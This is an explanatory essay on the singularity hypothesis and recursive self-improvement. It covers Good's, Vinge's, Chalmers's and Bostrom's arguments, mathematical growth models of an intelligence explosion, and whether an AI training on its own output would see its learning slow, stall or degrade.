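# The Singularity Hypothesis and Whether an Intelligence Explosion Would Be Followed by a Decline in Learning

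## The intelligence explosion argument and the claim that learning would decline

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will come to improve itself at an accelerating rate, until machines far surpass humans and history changes abruptly. This would happen through an intelligence explosion, a series of rapid gains in capability in which each system helps to build a better successor. The mathematician I. J. Good described the process in 1965, and for decades it was mainly a subject for philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. It now has practical relevance because AI systems already write code and run experiments for the development of later systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having one system do more and more of the work of building the next.

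Some critics argue that if an AI took over its own development, its learning would decline as it relied more and more on material it had produced itself. Present-day AI learns from examples, most of which originally came from people. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a fully enclosed system to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound loops until it breaks up into noise. Whether the comparison fits depends on how AI systems learn and on what a self-improving one would lose access to.

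### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design machines better than any human could. Good left the next step implicit. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to produce a machine better than itself. That machine would be a better designer still, and the process would repeat. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

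In his short argument, Good did not specify a rate of improvement or a number of rounds. He judged it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. He was closer in expecting the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. This matters for the criticism because Good treated improvement as a problem of design. A neural network's abilities depend on both its design and the material it learned from, and a better designer does not automatically have better material.

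### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to a remark by John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam wrote down. Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He added to Good's loop the claims that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and that the future beyond that point would be unpredictable because people would have to discard their existing models of it. Vinge also thought the event could come about through computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement, as well as through AI. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

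Vinge's main analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection can try things out in the world. Humans can try things out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems, and a machine could do the same much faster still. Though Vinge did not draw the connection, the analogy has some bearing on the claim that learning would decline, because a mind that tests ideas in its head instead of in the world relies on the picture of the world it already has.

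In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil treats the intelligence explosion as part of a longer history in which technological change has always been exponential. He claims that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Machines that can read and alter their own designs would continue the trend once human minds became too slow to sustain it. Kurzweil states that growth rates would stay finite, though growth would look vertical to people living through it.

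Kurzweil's singularity differs from a mathematical singularity, which is a point in time when the value in a growth model goes to infinity. Some models of self-improvement have such a point. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes a real system would reach it; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality before that point.

The singularity hypothesis has many versions. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, follows earlier writers in giving them a common form with three parts.

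The first is a quantity that grows, which in Good's version is the general intelligence of artificial systems. General intelligence is hard to measure, and some philosophers doubt that it is a single thing.

The second is accelerating growth, sustained over a long period. Steady exponential growth may not be enough. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Fast growth also often fails to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. It is now projected to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

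The third part of the hypothesis is a break in human history. Growth has to continue until machines are so far ahead of humans that the human future depends largely on them. Advocates commonly have in mind a gap of several orders of magnitude. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis because of the second part. The claim that learning would decline is another objection to that part, based on what would be available for a system to learn from while it grew.

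### Recursive self-improvement

The loop in which AI repeatedly does some or all of the work of making better AI is called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the intelligence explosion, and the singularity as the end state of that process.

The mechanism can run without the other two. Ord counts cases as recursive self-improvement even if humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. The "self" also does not have to be a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through a whole research operation of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers. It reserves the term *autonomous* recursive self-improvement for the stronger case, in which AI systems generate, evaluate and implement successive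 improvements with limited human direction.

An intelligence explosion requires each round of gains in AI to increase the capacity to make gains in the next, and this must continue, so AI's participation in AI development is not enough. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, cautions that even if the ability to improve AI is shown to rise over a limited number of generations, this does not imply sustained acceleration.

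### How a language model learns

Large language models are at the core of the systems that now take part in this loop. Developers train them in stages. In the first, pre-training, they gather an enormous body of text, mostly by human writers, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable.

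*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) describes the penalty for a bad prediction as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the words "water boils at 100 degrees" are followed by "Celsius", a model that gave "Celsius" a probability of one half receives a penalty of 1 bit, and a model that gave it one chance in a hundred receives about 6.6 bits. The penalty does not measure whether the text is true. Training pushes the model to match whatever produced the text. When people who could observe the world produced it, a model that matches them picks up much of what they knew.

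In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes text like its successful attempts more likely. In the form Salvaggio describes, a program marks each attempt right or wrong, which is often possible in mathematics and coding. Salvaggio credits this method with a number of the recent gains in both fields.

Synthetic data is training material that a model produced, rather than material taken from people or measurements. Self-training means training a model or its successor on material the model produced. Such material can enter training at almost any point. A model can write passages and worked problems for pre-training the next one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes all of the attempts. Models also criticise and grade answers, in which case their output is used to judge what is correct.

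The origin of the text matters, but so does whether the model receives an outside signal, meaning information or correction that does not depend on its current beliefs. This signal can come from new data, an experiment, a rule or a verifier (any procedure that judges whether an output is correct). A closed loop has no outside signal because the examples, targets and judgements all come from the model.

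| Arrangement | Who writes the text | What decides whether it is right | Outside signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training on human text | People | Agreement with the human text | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model | An answer key, test suite or proof checker | Yes |
| Self-training on examples that people select | The model | People | Yes |
| Closed loop | The model | The model | No |

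### The decline argument

In these terms the criticism has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An intelligence explosion needs AI that improves itself with ever less human help.
2. Such an AI learns more and more from its own output.
3. Learning from one's own output without an outside signal stalls or degrades.
4. So the explosion would fail, or a decline would follow it.

Premise 1 has some basis in the classic texts. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and Kurzweil summarised the idea as machines designing their next generation "without human intervention". Human involvement in every round would also limit the speed of progress, because no round could be shorter than the time people take to check or redesign something. Ord finds that growth cannot become infinite in finite time unless the time each round takes, called the generation time, rapidly approaches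 zero. Premise 1 is therefore convincing for the most extreme kind of explosion, but much weaker for a milder one in which AI multiplies the speed of progress while people stay involved.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, because people supply both labour and information. Zenil and colleagues distinguish between the two, noting that an autonomous scientific agent could read instruments, query databases, run experiments and submit its conjectures to independent verifiers with very little human labour. An earlier version of their paper treated as most realistic a path on which an AI starts with human data and the authentic share of its training material shrinks towards zero as it becomes more autonomous. But the current version attributes the problem to the loss of every channel through which evidence from the world could show that the system is wrong, and treats the absence of humans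 as a separate matter.

There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3. Both refer to a system's "own output", but premise 3 adds the condition "without an outside signal". A model that writes a million proofs and keeps those that a proof checker accepts satisfies premise 2, because it learns almost entirely from its own output. Premise 3 does not apply to it, because the proof checker provides an outside signal. To reach the conclusion, the critic must replace premise 2 with the stronger claim that a self-improving AI would learn from its own output *and* lose its outside signals. Most of the dispute is about whether that stronger claim is true.

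Premise 3 is the best supported of the three. Its simplest case can be shown without an experiment. A successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output will be the same as its predecessor if it learns perfectly, and nothing in the procedure makes any difference caused by imperfect learning an improvement. Zenil and colleagues develop this into a mathematical result about closed loops.

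The final step also assumes that the gains in an explosion come from training on text, but some could come from elsewhere. Ord lists AI systems that found better training algorithms and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Such improvements make the next model cheaper or faster to train regardless of what it learns from, and researchers can confirm them by measuring how long the computation takes.

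### Slowdown, stall and degradation

"Decline in learning" can mean any of three things, and the decline argument tends to slide between them.

In a *slowdown*, ability keeps improving, but each improvement takes longer than the last. For example, each new system might make half as many errors as the one before, with the first halving taking six months, the second a year and the third two years.

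A *stall* means that improvement stops. Suppose a model completes a certain sentence one way 70 percent of the time and another way 30 percent of the time. A successor that learns perfectly from an unlimited supply of the model's sentences will complete that sentence in the same proportions. So will the hundredth successor, which will be no better or worse than the original model.

*Degradation* is the loss of abilities the system already had. Suppose a model mentions a rare disease in one of every thousand case descriptions, as its human sources did, and then writes 500 descriptions for a successor that will learn from nothing else. The chance that none of the 500 mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61 percent. If none does, the successor never learns that the disease exists and cannot pass that knowledge on.

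A slowdown, a stall and a decline each require different evidence. If each advance in AI takes more research effort than the last, that suggests a slowdown, but gives no reason to expect any system to lose what it has learned. A proof that copying adds no information supports a stall but not a decline, since it also applies to perfect copies, which lose nothing. An experiment in which a model loses rare cases after training on its own output does show a decline, but only for that training method. Its implications for a self-improving AI are less clear, because a developer, human or machine, who notices the damage and has kept the earlier model can return to it, so progress would at most stall.

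Salvaggio's essay mixes two kinds of evidence. It supports the microphone comparison with an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on the research questions of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, before the papers were published. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents did badly, and in particular persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. This is a good reason to doubt that those agents could run an AI research programme unaided, but it is hardly evidence about what happens to a model that trains on its own writing, which is a different process with different causes of failure.

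### An explosion that never starts, and one that gives way

The decline argument concludes that either the intelligence explosion will never start, or it will start, perhaps carry AI well past human ability, and then give way to decline.

Vinge imagined what a future without the Singularity would look like. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex design work. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as both a golden age and the end of progress. The cause of this stall is unrelated to machines learning from themselves.

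Self-training does not easily explain why an intelligence explosion would never start. Early in the process, people still supply fresh text, set the tasks and check the results, so AI is far from learning only from its own output. A critic who thinks the explosion will not begin could argue more convincingly that AI cannot do the research, or that each advance takes too many resources, than that AI has run out of things to learn from people.

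The mechanism fits the second prediction better, because in that case a smaller share of what the system learns would come from outside as it became more autonomous. But by the time the loop closed, the system would be an excellent AI researcher, and the published literature already describes the hazards of closed loops. The critic has to explain why the system would keep using a training method that made its successors worse, when it could run an experiment or go back to an earlier model. Possible explanations are that the damage would not show up on the measures the system used to judge itself, or that outside information would become too slow or too expensive to collect at the pace the explosion required.

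The two predictions also have different implications for Good's conclusion. If the explosion never starts, Good was wrong. If it starts and later stops, whether he was right depends on the level at which it stops. Ord expects any real process of this kind to depart from the growth curve eventually, and points out that it could plateau many orders of magnitude above its starting point. An AI that stopped improving there, or even lost some of its ability afterwards, could still have far surpassed human intelligence.

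## How fast a self-improving system could grow

Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion start from one equation. It uses A for some measure of an AI system's ability, and makes the rate of improvement depend on A itself:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r, the returns parameter, sets how much a better system speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as good improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth, as with compound interest. A system twice as good improves less than twice as fast if r is below 1, and more than twice as fast if r is above 1.

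Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, so that A doubles every year when r is 1.

| r | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain | Reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 21.5 years | 86 years | Never |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 1.4 years | After about 7.2 years |

The infinity in the last row arises because the model fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. At r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about 0.93 years, and each later one takes 13 percent less time than the one before. Because the times shrink by a fixed proportion, they add up to a finite total, which here is 7.2 years.

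The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised at how little it takes to produce a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he set the growth rate to k times the current level raised to an exponent. With k and the starting level both equal to 1, an exponent of 1 + 1/n puts the singularity at time n, so an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1 and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. The singularity comes later as the exponent falls towards 1, but it disappears only at exactly 1.

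In the row for r = 0.8, growth slows, with each doubling taking 15 percent longer than the last. As long as k is positive, no value of r can make progress stop or reverse, because the rate of improvement stays above zero. A critic who expects self-training to stop or reverse progress is therefore disputing the form of the equation.

### Where the exponent comes from

Recent work derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

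rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5.

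The positive exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web. This was an easy gain that developers can make only once.

With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by pointing out that the population had grown too.

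AI could take the place of population growth, because better software supplies more research labour. Let A now be the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, the part in brackets is a constant, k, and the equation reduces to the original one with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2; if the values are swapped, r is 0.8. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

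*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for calculations of this kind. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each path by which A affects its own rate of improvement, then add the products. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In the case above, one path runs directly from existing technology to new ideas and contributes 1 − β. The other runs through the supply of AI labour and contributes 1 × λ. The sum is again 1 + λ − β. The rule makes it easy to add further influences, such as a shortage of data that weakens one of the links.

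Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and better software does not supply more of it in the same way. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for this with another exponent, α, for the contribution of thinking as opposed to experiments. Growth then accelerates only if λ × α is greater than β. With the earlier figures of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth no longer accelerates if α is one half, because λ × α is then only 0.3. They also use the letter r differently, for the ratio λα/β. Their r and the exponent used here pass 1 at the same point but otherwise take different values, so estimates from different papers are not directly comparable.

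The assumption that λ is at most 1 comes from experience with human researchers and may not apply to machines. Solomonoff (1985) argued in an afterthought to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that λ would be above 1 for a large machine. Human scientists exchange ideas through the narrow channel of language, whereas the parts of one machine would have access to each other in full detail. Multiplying the machine's processing capacity by some number should therefore multiply its scientific output by much more than that number. Solomonoff had no measurements to support this.

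### More researchers or better ones

In this derivation, A measures efficiency. When A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research, but no researcher becomes more intelligent. Ord points out that the result models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that a model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

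*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion and asks whether anyone inside a society of software minds could notice if everything sped up uniformly. The minds would do more per calendar year, but it is unclear whether they would be more intelligent.

Tadepalli doubts that quantity can substitute for quality in research. In Jones's model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

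To sustain rapid growth, a self-improving system must both become more efficient and learn to do more kinds of research task. Suppose AI can do nine tenths of the tasks in AI research, and research cannot advance unless all the tasks are done in fixed proportions. Unlimited AI labour would then make research at most ten times as fast, because the human staff could give the remaining tenth only ten times as much attention as before. Tadepalli's model lets tasks substitute for each other to some extent, which raises this ceiling but does not remove it. If AI instead learns to do more kinds of task without becoming more efficient, the same computing power is spread over more work. The number of AI researchers stays the same, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth when ideas keep getting harder to find.

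Tadepalli turns this into two conditions. Suppose a 1 percent advance in technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ percent. Let σ, between 0 and 1, measure how easily one task can substitute for another. Sustained acceleration requires both λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β. When η is 1, the first condition is the same as the earlier one, λ > β, so the simpler derivation omits the second condition. This version still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task, but that is more plausible than assuming it for research as a whole.

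### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation with A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a result of using a power of A, not of faster-than-exponential growth in general. Moravec had nearly reached the same conclusion earlier with a set of toy models.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and that knowledge in turn makes computers faster. If speed rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed rises with the square of knowledge, there is a singularity. The changeover lies somewhere between the two, and in 2003 Moravec found a case that falls in the gap. Ord works with a slightly simpler version:

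rate of improvement = A × log A

The logarithm grows with A, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. It never reaches infinity, because successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of time, and the sum of these times grows without limit even though each is shorter than the last.

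The general test uses the same idea. Write f(A) for whatever rule gives the rate of improvement. A small gain takes a time equal to the size of the gain divided by f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level of A to infinity

If the integral is finite and f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the integral is infinite, there is no singularity. A small change in f(A) can determine whether there is a singularity. For example, f(A) = A × log A doesn't produce one, but f(A) = A × (log A)² does.

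A rule like A × log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, because they learned a little from each other's work. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form for the same reason, and because it doesn't imply infinite knowledge in a finite world. Still, almost any crowding or increase in difficulty would push growth below exponential. If improvement were a smooth process, this middle case would have little practical importance.

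### Improvement comes in rounds

Improvement comes in steps, however, because someone has to design, train and test a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord observes that the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds up in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second when the two are 30 metres apart. Steps that short hardly matter, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

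If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, A reaches infinity after one year in the smooth model. If improvement instead comes once a year, and each round adds A² to A, then A is 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42 and 1,806, and it passes 3 million in the fifth year. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have taken place and each added a finite amount. The same holds for any rule f, however steep, as long as the rounds do not get shorter.

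Ord's singularity theorem uses the generation time, the length of one round, to state exactly when such growth reaches infinity in finite time. It requires two things:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before some date.
- The gains must add up to infinity, so that A passes every level.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, so A is still finite at that date. If the second fails, A stays below some ceiling no matter how many rounds there are. If both hold, infinitely many rounds happen before a fixed date, and A grows past every finite level by then.

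The standard illustration comes from Solomonoff's work and is given here in a simplified form that Ord uses. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Together, the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Solomonoff's own 1985 model was more gradual. Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. In the model, steady spending on AI enlarges the community of computer scientists, and a larger community cuts the cost faster. In the main case, the community reaches infinite size after about 11 years. Ten times the spending shortens this to between four and five years, and a tenth of the spending lengthens it to a little over 21, so the date is not very sensitive to spending.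 Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but expected at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

The simplified series would break down because the AI would run out of time to make new hardware. It would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in about a day and a half for the tenth doubling, and in about a tenth of a second for the thirtieth.

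The two conditions are separate, so meeting one by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, but there is no singularity because the total length of the rounds grows without limit. In the other example, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity after about 100 years, yet halfway there it has risen by less than 70. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it moves over any period that people would care about.

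The theorem also shows that if each round added half as much as the one before, the gains would have a finite total, and shorter rounds would only bring the system to that ceiling sooner. The same would be true of self-training if the critics are right that its gains keep shrinking and have a finite total. Gains that shrink more slowly can add up without limit, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do.

How far generation times can fall depends on what each generation involves. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, to months for a better pre-training method, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains from them would soon run out. But Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*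 that better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, and could keep making them faster. This is a good argument for shorter generation times, but Ord thinks they are very unlikely to shrink all the way towards zero.

If each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, growth will normally be faster than exponential but will not become infinite in a finite time. It could still be dangerous. Ord notes that AI that only made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress each year without changing the shape of the growth curve.

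### What to measure

So far A has been defined only by its role in the equation. This causes little trouble if A stands for efficiency, because doubling it clearly means getting twice as much research from the same computers. Intelligence is harder to measure because people disagree about which abilities count and how to weigh them. Some researchers hold that intelligence is the ability to learn efficiently, so a system's score should depend on how much data and computing power it needed to learn.

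Even if people agreed on how to rank every AI system, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are. Chess ratings, for example, use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its progress on the Elo scale is linear, and r is 0. But in the same games, its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year, which is exponential growth, with r equal to 1. A claim that AI progress is exponential or faster therefore means little without a stated scale.

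Whether there is a singularity depends less on the choice of measure. Elo is a logarithm of the odds, and if the odds grow without limit by some date, so does their logarithm. Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Switching between similar measures never changes whether or when there is a singularity, though it can change whether growth is exponential.

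Some measures of an AI system could go to infinity without its abilities becoming unlimited. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system's mean time between failures rises from 10 hours to 100 and then 1,000. Its chance of completing a one-hour task without error rises from about 90 percent to 99 and then 99.9. If the time between failures went to infinity, the success rate would only reach 100 percent. That may be hard to achieve, but it would not be paradoxical, and the system would be perfect only at that kind of task. Ord puts the widely used time horizon of the evaluation organisation METR in much the same class. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. An infinite time horizon would not show that a system was creative or could learn from few examples.

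The choice of measure matters for the claim that learning would decline, because one measure can rise quickly while another levels off. Ord suggests that even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods succeed in fields with no clear way to check an answer. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. In their model, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Self-improvement could therefore accelerate on tasks that are easy to check while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly.

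### Why past growth cannot settle the matter

When the exponent is close to the dividing line, ordinary measurement error makes it very hard to tell from AI's rate of improvement which side it is on. In the example with k at 0.693, A grows a thousandfold in 10.7 years if the exponent is 0.98 and in 9.3 years if it is 1.02. Few measurements of AI ability would be precise enough to distinguish the two, yet A reaches infinity in year 72 with the higher exponent and never does with the lower one.

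Even perfect measurements of past growth could not show whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and the measurements cover only the levels that AI has already reached. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is finite at every date, so there would be no singularity, even though the first three months look like growth towards one.

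Cunningham and colleagues describe how a real acceleration could be temporary, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. Progress may speed up at first. But even if the second step came to need no computing power, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the first step. A spurt can also end because a method nears its limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

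The same limitation applies to the argument that learning would decline. In that argument, f(A) would fall to zero or below at a level of autonomy that AI has not yet reached. Rapid progress so far therefore does not refute it, nor would a slower year confirm it, so the evidence has to come from how self-training works.

Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at whether r has been rising or falling, and at how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

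## Whether each system could design a better one

Good gave no reason to expect a high value of r, the exponent in the growth equation. Even if every machine could build one better than itself, the gains could keep shrinking and add up to very little. The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing argument, and much of the later dispute is about whether he succeeded.

### Chalmers's three premises

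Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long.
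2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A war, a shortage of resources, or a decision not to build a successor could prevent this. Chalmers thought lack of motivation was the most likely obstacle.

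Chalmers supports equivalence by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His case for extension relies on human-level AI being built by a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously such a method, since getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is, because researchers who had reached human-level AI that way could improve the learning algorithm and continue the learning process. Chalmers does not say what the system would learn from in the extra time.

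Chalmers's argument depends mostly on amplification, which in turn depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent again, and after 49 such steps intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold. Chalmers also raises the possibility that the gain halves at each step, from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on. Every system would still be more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent.

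The thesis does not have to hold forever or for every kind of system, since a hundred steps within one family of designs might be enough. Chalmers shows that the argument works for general intelligence and also for any narrower ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it, and he regards the strength of that link as an open question.

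Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and concludes that a small difference in design ability can be the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the example is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of improvement. He also objects that the example concerns skill at design, which is different from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but it is not obvious that the machines Turing designed had any design ability.

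In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator on his original article had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, would also be better at teaching teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. One likely flaw is that pupils' brains limit what even an excellent teacher can achieve. AI design may not have a comparable limit, but the form of Good's argument cannot establish that.

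### Bostrom's fraction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the same issue as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom expected optimisation power to climb steeply after crossover, the point at which most of the improvement comes from the system itself. He also expected recalcitrance to stay low or fall, because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, its owners could buy more hardware, or one missing insight could suddenly make everything else work. Bostrom concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take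 between minutes and years.

Some of these gains are available only once, and developers may use them up early. A participant in the reading group asked why an AI would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models have developed in that order, with the reading first. Thorstad adds that what a great library contains is already part of humanity's collective knowledge, which has brought people only limited progress.

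Bostrom's most dramatic figures depend on recalcitrance falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would be only exponential. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) considers the case where recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. A system twice as intelligent then applies twice the effort to a problem twice as hard, so its intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each year.

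To show that recalcitrance could fall, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. If constant effort keeps doubling a system's capacity, each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit of capacity falls. Thorstad objects that the effort that went into chips was far from constant, and that the capacity of a chip is not intelligence. The first objection weakens Bostrom's argument much less than the second.

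### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants equivalence for the sake of argument, accepting that machines may approach human intelligence. He mainly disputes amplification, and his most developed objection is to the proportionality thesis. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A better designer would likewise face harder design problems, so a 10 percent gain in its ability might produce a gain of less than 10 percent in the next system.

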